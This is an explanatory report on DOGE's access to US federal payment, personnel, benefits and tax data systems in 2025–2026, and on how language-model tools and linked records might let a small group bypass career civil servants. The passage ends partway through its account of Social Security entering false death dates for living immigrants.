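# DOGE's access to US federal data systems and the concern that AI could let a few people run the executive branch

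## What DOGE was, and why civil servants limit a president's power

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a temporary initiative in the executive branch of the United States government. President Donald Trump created it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and it closed on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, it was never a cabinet department, which only Congress can create. Trump told it to modernise government software and, within weeks, to help cut staff, spending and regulations. Small DOGE teams gained access to government payment, personnel and benefits systems, and they used AI tools to sort contracts, grants, employees' messages and regulations. Several writers on the risks of AI saw this as an early glimpse of a government they feared, one that a few people could run with software, without the cooperation of the officials who do the work now.

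### The executive order

Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), established DOGE in two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds officials but cannot override a law that Congress has passed.

Trump renamed an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. The unit was founded in 2014 inside the White House budget office. He made it a separate part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for him, under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. Within the renamed service he set up a second body, the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization, with an 18-month agenda and an end date of 4 July 2026. The head of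 a temporary organisation may appoint people outside the ordinary competitive hiring process, so it can bring in staff quickly.

The order also put DOGE inside the agencies. Each agency head had 30 days to form a "DOGE Team" of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. The agency head chose the members in consultation with the DOGE Service's administrator. The lead had to advise the agency head and coordinate with the DOGE Service, so each team worked for its agency but was also connected to the White House. The agency head formally kept the authority to make decisions.

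Trump told agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. He set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, where he had the power. He required the service to follow "rigorous data protection standards" but did not define them.

"Unclassified" records include tax returns, disability claims, the bank details behind benefit payments and employees' disciplinary files, because classification protects only national security secrets. Other laws protect these records. In the order, Trump did not distinguish between read access, which is permission to view or copy a system's contents, and write access, which is permission to change them. Administrator access, the highest level, also lets its holder grant or remove other people's access. Members of Congress and others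 worried that such broad access could lead to both disclosure and tampering, according to *DOGE* (2026), a data protection report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

Three more orders in February 2025 widened the teams' work. Agency heads preparing large staff cuts had to consult their team lead on plans for new hiring. Agency heads also had to coordinate with the teams in reviewing regulations for possible repeal, and consult the team lead in reviewing contracts and grants to decide which to end or change. Each job means reading a very large amount of text and making a decision about every item, which makes automation attractive.

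### Who ran it, and how it ended

Amy Gleason led DOGE in law, though not in practice, as acting administrator of the DOGE Service from 18 February 2025. According to a separate GAO report, *DOGE: Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), one of the service's officials testified under oath that only the acting administrator had authority over its other employees.

The best-known person in the effort was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk was a senior adviser to the president and a special government employee, a temporary status that allows no more than 130 days of work in a year. Administration officials maintained that Musk held no position in the DOGE Service, but Trump said in February 2025 that Musk was the leader of the overall effort. Steve Davis, a senior adviser within the service, had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organisation before Gleason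 took office. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress in June 2025 that Davis had led the service. Musk and Davis had both left in May. The confusion mattered because courts and auditors trace responsibility through offices, and Musk held no office in the body that carried out the effort.

GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026. At least 128 of them had left those positions by the end of that period. The count understates DOGE's size because it omits team members who worked only at an agency, and ten agencies had not given the auditors the information they requested. It also overstates DOGE's size because it includes 127 "digital services" experts or consultants, many of whom had probably come from the old Digital Service, where engineers held similar titles. Whatever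 its exact size, DOGE was tiny compared with the federal workforce of more than two million.

Some of these people held several posts at once. One volunteer at the DOGE Service also held positions at the departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Labor and the Treasury. Gleason was also an employee of Health and Human Services. Others were detailees, people employed by one agency and lent to another. These arrangements matter because the law on access to personal records depends partly on which agency a person works for.

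In November 2025 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity" (Fortune, 2025). He then clarified on X that DOGE might lack central leadership under the DOGE Service but that its principles were "alive and well". Two federal employees told Fortune that DOGE was still active. Its temporary organisation reached its end date on 4 July 2026 (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). The order did not end the wider DOGE Service, and GAO noted that the Service's staff and the agency teams could carry on the same work. DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings, but GAO found that some of the savings it had advertised never happened (Robles, 2026, *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*).

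### The workforce it was meant to shrink

Counts of the federal workforce vary with which agencies they include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the total at 3.015 million in January 2025, including the Postal Service, according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal employment has fallen by 277,000 under Trump* (2026). GAO collected numbers from 22 of the 24 largest agencies, excluding the Postal Service, and found that employment fell from 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026, The Center Square reported.

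OPM's *Workforce Changes* has the best current figure for the reduction, net of new hires. It reports 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, though some Defense Department data for September is still missing. Just The News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* gives a higher figure of about 340,000, evidently using the Bureau's wider count. Both reductions are roughly 11 percent of their respective starting totals.

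The losses were uneven. The Department of Education lost more than 45 percent of its staff and the Department of Homeland Security only about 1 percent, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). DOGE did not cause all the losses, and there is even less reason to attribute them to AI, since departures do not show that software has taken over the work. According to OPM, 141,084 people took the deferred resignation offer, under which they agreed to leave and received full pay on leave until their departure date. A hiring freeze, early retirements and layoffs account for much of the rest. About 65 percent of the 2025 departures came in the second half of the year, after Musk had left.

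### Why a president needs officials, and why that is a check

A career civil servant is a government employee hired on merit who stays on when presidents change. The president also brings in about 4,000 political appointees, and agencies can dismiss many of them at any time, with no right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. By law, an agency can dismiss most career employees only for reasons related to their conduct or performance, or through layoffs that follow set rules, and the employees can appeal. New employees on probation have much weaker protection.

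Career officials must carry out lawful orders, even ones they think foolish, and an agency can discipline those who don't. But they can refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and federal statute forbids punishing them for it. They can also delay an order by asking for it in writing, sending it to the lawyers, or insisting on the full procedure. If they resign, the agency loses someone who knows how the system works, and the resignation often brings publicity. They can also report what they have seen to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), to Congress, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against whistleblowers.

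A president who wants the tax authority to audit a political opponent needs employees to open the case, pull the returns, review them and sign the letters, and each of those people can see that something is wrong. Congress built on this in 1998 by making it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. It also required any tax employee who receives such a request to report it, a safeguard that works only if the request has to pass through an employee.

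This check is imperfect. Officials who refuse an order may wait months or years for a judge to decide whether they were right, and many cannot afford to lose their salary in the meantime. Sometimes officials comply, as in 1942, when the Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood-level counts that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. There is also a serious objection in principle. Voters elect the president but not the civil service, so an official who delays a lawful policy is thwarting an election result. Supporters of the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control the whole executive branch, see much of this check as a defect. But even under that theory the president has to obey the law, and officials are often the first people able to notice when the president breaks it.

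Congress placed a related limit on information in the Privacy Act of 1974. Trump could remove regulations by executive order, but not a statute like this one. Under the Act, an agency may not disclose a record about an individual without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers the agency's own staff, but only those who need the record to do their jobs. A clerk handling a benefits claim may open the claimant's file but may not browse the neighbours' files. A newcomer's request for a database therefore raises the questions of whether that person works for the agency that keeps it and which duty requires the records. Both questions came up in the lawsuits over DOGE's access to Treasury and Social Security data.

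### How a language model sorts documents

The AI tools in the episode were mostly language models, AI systems that can classify, summarise and write text when given instructions, known as a prompt. To sort ten thousand contracts, a programmer writes one prompt, such as "Answer YES if this contract is for consulting, otherwise NO, and give a reason." A short program joins that prompt to the text of the first contract, sends both to the model, saves the reply in a spreadsheet and moves on to the next contract. The model's developers trained it on an enormous body of text until it became good at predicting which words come next. It produces its answer in the same way, as a likely continuation of the prompt and the contract, rather than by looking the contract up in a list. This works surprisingly well, and it takes minutes, while a team of readers would need weeks.

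The model can also make mistakes that are easy to miss. Suppose a contract is headed "professional services" but pays for boiler inspections, which it first mentions forty pages in. If the program sends only the first few pages, the model will probably answer YES and add a fluent reason, because nothing in those pages points the other way and the prompt allows no third answer. A vague criterion causes similar trouble. If the prompt asks whether a contract is "essential", the model will apply some meaning of the word, perhaps not the one the agency's engineers or nurses would use. The wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but no model can account for pages it never received, and someone who knows the contract still has to check the result. In a government agency, that person is usually a career civil servant.

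Officials limit a president because the president cannot govern without them. Writers on AI risk call it AI-enabled power concentration when a small group uses AI to gain or keep power that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. If software could read the files, choose what to cut and carry out the decision, an unlawful order might never reach anyone able to refuse it. Can AI remove a leader's need for officials' cooperation, and how far did it do so in the agencies DOGE entered?

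## How a small team got into payment, personnel and benefits systems

Before DOGE's people could use software to sort agencies' files, they needed accounts on the agencies' computers. Within about a month of the inauguration, they had accounts at the Treasury bureau that pays the government's bills, OPM, the Social Security Administration, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of the country's foreign aid.

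USAID workers who sued in February 2025 alleged in their complaint, *J. Doe v. Musk* (2025), that Musk would routinely pick a programme, install a team at the agency that ran it, demand the core computer systems, and then threaten or remove anyone who stood in the way. The complaint gives only one side, and the sworn evidence is messier, but much the same sequence occurred more than once. DOGE's people asked for access, and a career official refused or asked what it was for. A political appointee or the White House overrode the official, who then left or went on leave, and DOGE's people got their accounts. Events at Treasury and Social Security fit this sequence closely. The order differed at USAID, where the removals began before the best-known dispute over access, and at OPM, where DOGE got access first and career staff lost theirs afterwards.

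### Read, write and administrator access

Even read access carries risks. A reader can copy records, even if only by screenshot, and one complicated search could overload a live payment system, as a career official who oversaw technology at Treasury's payments bureau warned in the *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025).

With write access, the same person could replace a payee's bank account number, raise an employee's pay grade or mark a living pensioner as dead. An administrator who starts with read-only access can usually grant himself other permissions, and can often install software or change the logs that record who did what.

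Agencies sometimes granted this highest level of access very quickly. Luke Farritor, a DOGE engineer, joined the Department of Health and Human Services on loan on 21 January 2025. On his second day, the department made him an administrator of the system that sends grant money to recipients and stores their Social Security numbers.

An engineer with a copy of a payment system's source code, the text of its programs, can see how the system checks and routes payments. Changes to that copy don't affect real payments until someone installs them on the production system, the one in use.

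### Treasury: who may stop a payment

Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes 87.8 percent of the federal government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year, according to Vona Robinson, a career official who helps run them (*Affidavit of Vona Robinson*, 2025). Judge Jeannette Vargas wrote in her *Opinion and Order* (2025) that the bureau handles more than 1.2 billion transactions a year, including payments to states for Medicaid, schools and foster care.

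The agency that owes money decides whether to pay it, and Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes the payment on the agency's instruction. The agency first sends the bureau a file of payees, amounts and bank details, which arrives in the "landing zone" of a program called the Payment Automation Manager. The bureau checks the file, partly against a list of people and firms the government should not pay, and reports anything suspicious to the agency. An agency official then certifies the payments in a second program, the Secure Payment System, and the bureau pays.

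David Lebryk relied on this division of labour when he refused to shut off USAID payments. He was a career official with more than 30 years' service and the acting Treasury secretary in the administration's first days. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, by Polantz and Mattingly, reports that Musk's associates at Treasury asked him four days after the inauguration to stop all USAID payments immediately. Lebryk replied that he did not believe Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency". *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, attributes the request to Dan Katz, the department's chief of staff, and dates it to 24 January. It also says that Tom Krause, the head of Treasury's DOGE team, wrote back the next day to press for access.

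Secondary accounts disagree about what made Lebryk leave. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), he retired when Krause and DOGE requested access to sensitive data, but the emails CNN described were about stopping payments. Both could be true, since the access was a means of stopping the payments. Accounts also conflict on when his superiors overruled him. The nearest sworn date comes from Robinson, who stated that on or about 26 January Treasury's leadership approved a process for identifying USAID payment files and flagging them to the State Department.

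That process did less than Lebryk's visitors had asked for. Lebryk had objected to stopping payments that an agency had already certified, and the process would catch files in the landing zone, before certification. His objection may have changed the design even though he lost the argument. He announced his retirement on 31 January.

Treasury had appointed Krause as an unpaid consultant on 23 January, and he remained chief executive of Cloud Software Group, a large software company. Federal rules forbid consultants to manage staff or make final policy decisions. On 13 February Treasury moved him to a different kind of appointment and gave him the duties of fiscal assistant secretary, the official who oversees the payments bureau. A newspaper report excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Deputy to Oversee Powerful Treasury System as Musk Demands Cuts* describes this as Lebryk's old job. Krause had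 been one of the men behind the request that Lebryk refused three weeks earlier.

### What Marko Elez could read or change

The Treasury secretary approved a four-to-six-week plan that gave the DOGE team a view of the whole payment process. The team then had two members, Krause and Marko Elez, a software engineer who had worked at SpaceX and X. Only Elez received accounts, while Krause had "over the shoulder" access, meaning he could only watch while someone else used the system.

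The bureau's staff thought this risky and set conditions. Elez had to use a bureau laptop that logged everything he did. He was to have read-only access and run his reviews when the systems were less busy. According to Gioeli, the bureau had given auditors similar access to other Treasury systems, but had never given one person such access to so many systems.

On 28 January Elez received the laptop and copies of the source code for three payment programs. The copies were in a "sandbox", a closed-off area where he could edit them but not publish the result. On 3 February he received read access to the Payment Automation Manager's database and file system, and on 5 February an account on the Secure Payment System's database. The next morning, staff discovered that they had mistakenly given that account both read and write permission.

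The bureau corrected the setting and began an investigation. Gioeli swore that Elez had logged in to that database only once, during a supervised video walk-through, and that to the bureau's knowledge he never knew he could write to it. An early review of the logs found no unauthorised use, though the forensic work was unfinished when Gioeli signed. Elez resigned on 6 February, the same day the bureau corrected the setting. The better-known explanation for his resignation is that the Wall Street Journal had just asked the White House about racist posts from an account linked to him, but emptywheel's *Marko Elez "Resigned" the Day His Write Access to Payment Systems* emphasises the coincidence of dates.

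According to the sworn account, one man, Elez, could read live payment databases for about three days and could have written to one of them for roughly a day. That is far less access than early press coverage suggested. Wired reported on 4 February, citing unnamed sources, that he could write code on two of the payment systems.

The sworn account comes from the government's own witnesses, and Vargas found gaps in it. Several administrators watched Elez closely on 3 February but seem to have relied on the logs afterwards. Gioeli swore that the bureau could block USB drives on the laptop, but not that it had done so. Elez had also emailed people at DOGE from Treasury, and the department could not tell the judge whether those emails contained payment data. emptywheel's *The List of Rules Marko Elez Didn't Sign* quotes Treasury records that raise further doubt. When staff tried to set up a mainframe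 account for him, a message on 30 January specified read-only access, but another the next day specified read and write access.

The team's work on foreign aid payments did not depend on Elez having write access, so the difference between reading and writing is also easy to overstate. On 27 January the State Department decided to intercept USAID's files itself, before they reached Treasury. Four days later Treasury's leadership directed the bureau to look for payments from four other accounts: one at the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a small aid agency, and three for refugee programmes. Career staff searched the landing zone by hand, and at some point Elez helped to automate the review. Copies of the files they found were to go to the State Department for a decision the same day.

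By 10 February this process had flagged five files. The State Department decided that it had no authority over four of them and released them within hours. An official at the Millennium Challenge Corporation withdrew the fifth. Robinson swore that, to the best of her knowledge, the DOGE team's work had not caused the bureau to miss any certified payment.

The practical effect was tiny, but the purpose matters because Treasury had assured members of Congress on 4 February that the team had read-only access and was reviewing the integrity of payments as part of an audit. The Associated Press, in a story reproduced in The Jackpot's *DOGE Was Tasked With Stopping Treasury Payments to USAID*, reported that DOGE's efforts to stop the aid payments undermined that assurance. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* raises the possibility that Elez didn't need write access because he could have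 had civil servants make changes for him. The affidavits do not show that he had the payment programs changed this way, but the searches for aid payments worked in much the same way, with career staff carrying out what the department's leaders had approved. Those staff knew what was happening, and one of their managers described it to a court within two weeks.

A judge barred the team from the payment records on 8 February. Treasury rebuilt the team and trained its members, and by May the team had five people, including Krause. Judge Vargas then allowed the newer members to access the records, according to Legal Insurrection (2025).

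### OPM: personnel files and an email address for the whole workforce

OPM holds records on millions of current and former federal workers, including their Social Security numbers, home addresses, pay and appraisals. The administration installed a new acting director on inauguration day, and DOGE appears to have met little resistance from the agency's leaders. The Washington Post, citing agency officials, reported that at least six of DOGE's people received broad access to the personnel systems that afternoon and three more about a week later.

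Judge Denise Cote later found that OPM's officials "violated the law and bypassed its established cybersecurity practices" when they first gave DOGE broad access (Doubleday, *Judge finds OPM broke law in granting data access to DOGE*, 2025). She thought it "especially unlikely" that any DOGE agent had ever needed administrator access at OPM (Privacy Daily, *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data*, 2025). Treasury staff at least planned for read-only access and treated anything more as an error to correct.

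At the end of January, Musk's aides revoked some senior OPM career employees' access to data systems, including the main database of federal personnel records, according to two anonymous OPM officials cited by Reuters. One of the officials complained that career staff could no longer see what the aides were doing with the systems. Anonymous officials are weaker evidence than Treasury's affidavits, and the report concerned only some systems. But if the report is right, the aides had found a quieter way around career staff than dismissing them. The employees kept their jobs and salaries but could not log in to those systems, so they could not notice an improper search or object to it.

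OPM also gained the ability to email nearly all civilian federal employees directly. Until then it had mostly sent guidance to agencies, which passed it on to their employees. In the last week of January, workers across the government received test messages from a new address, hr@opm.gov, asking them to reply "yes". On 28 January OPM used the address to send the deferred resignation offer, which employees could accept by replying "resign". On 22 February it used the address to ask employees for about five things they had done in the past week. Officials reportedly planned to have AI review the replies.

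The system was technically simple. It needed only a list of names and work email addresses and a mailbox for the answers, and it did not let anyone change personnel records. Two federal employees sued over it within days because OPM had not published a privacy assessment, and OPM produced one on 5 February. A message sent through the departments passes lawyers and managers who can question it, explain it or hold it back. The new list let a few people at OPM bypass them, make an offer to some two million workers in an afternoon and collect the answers in one place. Managers still had some influence, and in February several agencies told their staff not to answer the request for a list of achievements, at least for the time being.

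DOGE had access to some OPM systems for longer than others. Later in 2025 the agency told the court that five DOGE agents still worked there but could no longer access the workers' data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

### USAID: removals first, then the systems

At USAID, the administration removed the people most likely to object before the dispute over access escalated. It put more than 50 senior officials on leave in the first week (Knickmeyer and Lee, 2025). On 30 January, the career employee who had carried out that order rescinded it and called the purge "illegal". The administration promptly put this employee on leave too, according to emails described in Stars and Stripes (2025).

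Two days later, members of the DOGE team tried to enter restricted areas of the headquarters that held classified material. John Voorhees, the agency's director of security, and his deputy refused because the visitors lacked the necessary clearances. The Associated Press, citing one current and one former official, reported that the administration put both men on leave and that the team got in that day. A DOGE spokeswoman said nobody had accessed classified material without proper clearance. Whichever account is right, Trump's order did not cover the request, because it promised DOGE access only to unclassified records.

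*Thank you for your service* (McLaughlin, Bond and Tanis, 2025) reports that by 4 February the administration had told the whole staff that they would go on leave at 11:59 p.m. that Friday. Many had already lost access to their computers. On 18 March Judge Theodore Chuang ordered Musk and DOGE to restore current employees' access to email, payment and other electronic systems, according to CBS News. Locking out a workforce requires either administrator access or an instruction to someone who has it, so control of the systems had passed to people willing to shut the staff out.

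The most serious allegation at USAID is that two DOGE engineers rejected payments that the agency's leaders had already approved. On 28 January Secretary of State Marco Rubio exempted life-saving aid from the freeze on foreign assistance. According to press accounts, USAID managers then assembled batches of qualifying payments, and the agency's interim leaders approved them. The engineers reportedly rejected them in the agency's payment system, ticking boxes one payment at a time.

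These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. Enrich, who worked to carry out the exemption in USAID's global health bureau, gives them some support in written testimony to the Senate. By 2 March, when the administration put him on leave, the bureau had lost nearly all the contracts it needed for the work, and the power to approve the aid had moved to the agency's front office. His testimony confirms that the exempted aid did not flow, but it does not establish who ticked the boxes. The disruption also affected staff abroad. One plaintiff, posted to a dangerous part of Central America, feared losing phone, electricity and internet service because of interference with the payment system, according to Techdirt's *It's A Start*, a summary of the judge's findings.

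If the accounts are accurate, DOGE used the same kind of permission at USAID that Elez held by accident at Treasury and apparently never used. It did not need AI, because two people with the right permissions and some patience could undo decisions that a chain of managers had made.

Justice Department lawyers denied that DOGE was in charge at USAID. They argued that the agency's own leaders had halted the spending and put staff on leave, and that Musk could only advise the president and pass on his directives, ABA Journal reported. There is also much less evidence about levels of access at USAID than at Treasury, and not enough to establish how many DOGE members held accounts or when each account began and ended.

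### Social Security: the demand for everything

The Social Security Administration pays over $1.5 trillion a year to about 70 million people, and it has issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers. Its files hold people's lifetime earnings, their bank details and, for disability claims, records of psychiatric care, addiction treatment and HIV tests.

Much of what is known about DOGE's arrival at the Social Security Administration comes from Tiffany Flick, the acting chief of staff, who had worked there for almost 30 years. Judge Ellen Hollander's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out Flick's sworn account at length. On 30 January Leland Dudek, then an adviser in an anti-fraud office, told Flick that two DOGE associates would be coming. Flick told him to break off contact with them and send them to the commissioner's office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

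One of the two, Michael Russo, became chief information officer on 3 February, which made him responsible for granting access to the agency's systems. He asked to bring in Akash Bobba, a software engineer who was already helping DOGE elsewhere. There were problems with Bobba's background check for a few days. On 10 February several people, including DOGE's Steve Davis, pressed the agency to give him access that day, and it swore him in over the phone at about 9 p.m.

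Flick arranged for Bobba to have read access to an anonymised copy of the Numident, the master file of Social Security numbers, in a sandbox. She believed this would let him answer DOGE's questions about fraud without seeing anyone's identity. The staff had prepared the copy in a hurry and it had faults. On 15 February, instead of waiting for a better one, Russo and other DOGE officials demanded full access to the Enterprise Data Warehouse, which contains the Numident and the main benefit records. Russo repeatedly said that Bobba needed "everything, including source code". Russo had also obtained an opinion from the federal chief information officer, a presidential appointee in the White House budget office, that he could grant this access.

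Michelle King, the acting commissioner of Social Security, asked why the work required so much access but received no answer. On 16 February the White House emailed her that the president had made Dudek acting commissioner. Dudek was on administrative leave at the time over allegations that he had improperly shared information with Musk's team, according to Nextgov's *Lawsuit outlines how DOGE pushed for access to Social Security systems* (2025). King and Flick left, and Dudek approved the access, which the career officials' questions had delayed by about a day.

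The DOGE team at the Social Security Administration (SSA) grew to eleven, five of them special government employees and six on loan from other agencies. One member's appointment form included a request for access to "all SSA systems and the associated source code". Flick estimated that only 30 or 40 of the agency's roughly 57,000 employees had that much access, all of them highly trained. She said that in a fraud review, an analyst normally starts with anonymised data and opens named records only for cases that look suspicious.

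Hollander ordered the agency on 20 March to cut off the team's access to personal records, with limited exceptions. Four days later, Dudek declared that it had done so. In January 2026 the Justice Department had to correct this and other statements, in a notice that a lawyer for the unions that had sued passed to the appeals court (Swift 2026, *AFSCME v. SSA*). A team member had searched the Numident until about 9:30 on the morning of 24 March, and the access ended only around noon. Another member had access to ten further sets of personal data from 26 March to 2 April but did not use it. From 9 April to 11 June, another had a call-centre profile that could show personal records, and the agency did not know whether anyone had looked at them.

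The notice also listed access that the agency had left out of its sworn account of 12 March, including three team members' access to employees' personnel records and a shared workspace in which six could exchange data. The agency said it had believed each statement when it made it. That may well be true, but it makes the official accounts less reassuring, because it means that for months the people responsible for the system did not know exactly who could see what in it. They also learned only later that team members had shared data through an outside server.

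The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025. The Social Security Administration no longer had a DOGE team by April 2026, according to its *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026).

### The government's defence

The administration's main legal argument was that agency heads had hired these people or borrowed them from other agencies, and that an agency may show its own employees the records they need for their work. This argument largely succeeded at Treasury, where the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the department in March 2026. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) described the team's access as "unprecedented" but found that everyone who received it was a Treasury employee at the time. Gioeli also knew of no bureau policy that kept political appointees or special government employees out of the payment systems.

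Being employed by an agency did not necessarily make someone independent of DOGE, though. Krause insisted that he worked for Treasury and not for DOGE, yet he sent DOGE regular updates and took "high-level policy direction" from it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland called such people at OPM, Treasury and the Department of Education "DOGE affiliates" because their principal role was to carry out the DOGE agenda, whatever their job titles. Flick swore that several team members at Social Security got into the data before anyone had completed the agreements lending them to the agency.

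The claim that DOGE had read-only access is fair for Treasury, apart from the mistaken setting, but it isn't true of DOGE in general, because DOGE had administrator access at Health and Human Services. The claim also addresses only the worry about tampering, not the objection to strangers reading private information such as psychiatric records.

The search for fraud had a real basis. GAO had criticised the government for years over improper payments and poor fraud detection, and Krause cited its reports in his declarations. A new administration is entitled to investigate this, and it might reasonably see a career official's demand for a detailed justification as another delay. But the DOGE team at Treasury was also working on the foreign aid freeze, which had nothing to do with fraud. At Social Security, the government did not identify specific fraud-detection efforts to the court until 26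 March, after the team had had access to the records for about five weeks and then lost it.

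## What was done with the data: copying, linking and new uses

DOGE's teams said they needed so many records to find fraud, and finding fraud often does require comparing one agency's files with another's. Checking an agency's pension payments against Social Security's death records, for example, can reveal pensions still being paid to people who have died. Linking or merging records that agencies had held separately is called data consolidation. People with access to linked records can answer questions that no single agency could, including questions unrelated to fraud.

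### What a link adds

A hypothetical woman, Ana, entered the United States in 2023 on humanitarian parole, which is temporary permission to come and stay. She received a work permit and a Social Security number. Her son, a citizen born in the United States, has a disability benefit that Social Security pays into her bank account. Three agencies hold files on her.

| Agency | What its file contains | What it lacks |
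|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Current address, employer, wages | Whether her parole has ended |
| Social Security | Her bank account, her son's diagnosis | Whether her parole has ended |
| Homeland Security | The date her parole ended, her address in 2023 | Where she lives and works now |

A program can take Ana's Social Security number from the Homeland Security file, find the same number in the other two files and write everything into one row. Anyone who opens that row learns that her parole has ended, where she lives, who employs her, which bank she uses and that her son is ill.

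The bigger change is that an official can ask for everyone whose parole has ended, sorted by town or employer, and get a list in seconds, without starting from one person like Ana. While the files are separate, the official has to request the data for that list from two other agencies, where somebody can ask what it is for.

Under the Privacy Act, an agency may give records to law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the records and the investigation. Social Security's own rules are narrower and allow this sharing for serious violent crimes, if the person has been indicted or convicted, or for crimes against benefit programmes. Lawyers for Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security executive, set out these rules in a disclosure that two Democratic senators attached to a letter (Blumenthal and Warren 2026). Congress amended the Privacy Act in 1988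 to regulate computer matching. Agencies that match their files to check benefits generally need a written agreement, and they must verify a match before they cut anyone's payments.

Verification matters because linking files spreads the errors in each. If Ana becomes a citizen and never tells Social Security, its file will still list her as a non-citizen, and a search for non-citizens will wrongly flag her.

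### The order against silos, the tax interface and the Homeland Security database

In *Executive Order 14243*, Trump (2025) told agency heads to eliminate "information silos". He signed it on 20 March 2025, the day Judge Hollander barred Social Security's DOGE team from personal records. Agency heads had to give officials that he or they designated full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. They also had to let officials share and consolidate records within and between agencies, and had 30 days to rescind any guidance that prevented this.

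Agency heads also had to review their system of records notices, the public notices that list what records an agency keeps and with whom it may share them. The Privacy Act lets an agency share records for a "routine use" only if it has published that use and the use is compatible with the reason it collected the records. An agency can therefore widen what it may lawfully share by rewriting a notice. Trump also demanded "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties.

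He told agencies to follow the law in doing all this, so the Privacy Act still applied. He gave fraud, overpayments and inefficiency as his reasons. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, argued that the order went against good data security practice and served deportation efforts at the expense of privacy.

DOGE's best-known project at the IRS was a plan, reported by Wired in April 2025, to build a single "mega API" in about 30 days. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another. This one would cover all the agency's systems, letting an approved user reach names, addresses, tax returns and employment records from a single place.

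Tax data did reach immigration officials, but in a cruder form. In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed that the IRS could share immigrants' tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. According to a November 2025 ruling by Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ICE later sent the IRS about 1.28 million names, and the IRS supplied addresses for roughly 47,000 of them.

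Homeland Security built a linked system by expanding an old one called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the department that handles immigration applications, had long run SAVE so that other agencies could check whether an immigrant qualified for a benefit. In spring 2025 USCIS and DOGE connected it to Social Security's records. State officials could then search by Social Security number, check people born in the United States as well as immigrants, and upload whole voter rolls.

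The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) cites press reports that Steve Davis told Social Security officials DOGE's ultimate goal was "joining all data across government". In April 2025 House Democrats said a whistleblower had told them of a plan for a "master database". Two DOGE engineers, Edward Coristine and Aram Moghaddassi, also received access to the USCIS "data lake", which stores many kinds of records together. This is evidence of intent and access, but it falls well short of showing that anyone completed a single database covering the whole government. The well-documented links each join particular agencies.

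### Living immigrants in the death records

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead. The agency reported that number to its inspector general, who passed it on to Senator Ron Wyden (SSA OIG, 2025). Press reports gave slightly higher figures.

The Social Security Administration had recently set up a way to add deaths in bulk. Its master file, the Numident, held more than three million records of people who would have been over about 115 but had no date of death. Musk had wrongly claimed that such people were drawing benefits. Schofield told the DOGE team that they weren't, but the team wanted the dates added anyway. Staff screened out anyone who might be alive, then added dates for the rest overnight in batches of hundreds of thousands. They had planned to wait two to four weeks after a test run to see whether anyone turned up alive, but Leland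 Dudek, the acting commissioner, told them not to.

On 7 April Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, sent Dudek two memos. She asked him to take all lawful measures to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. Her department supplied a list, and the next day Schofield's office learned that it was to enter dates of death for the people listed. Schofield refused because nobody had any evidence that they had died. The agency's lawyers told him that such entries would be illegal, and his supervisor agreed.

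Scott Coulter had the dates entered through another office. He had arrived with the DOGE team in February and become chief information officer on 27 March, a week after Hollander's order. According to Schofield's disclosure, which also draws on anonymous colleagues, Coulter told his staff that the White House was calling him about the list and that the dates had to be entered that day. When they asked for a few days to check it, he threatened to give the job to John Solly, a DOGE engineer. The staff finished checking by the following morning and flagged about 40 records in which the details didn't match. Someone in Coulter's office, whom the disclosure does not identify, then entered 8 March 2025 as the date of death for everyone on the list.

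The agency told its inspector general that Dudek had directed the action. The Daily Herald reported that Noem and Dudek had both signed memoranda authorising it, but Schofield did not know of any signed by Dudek.

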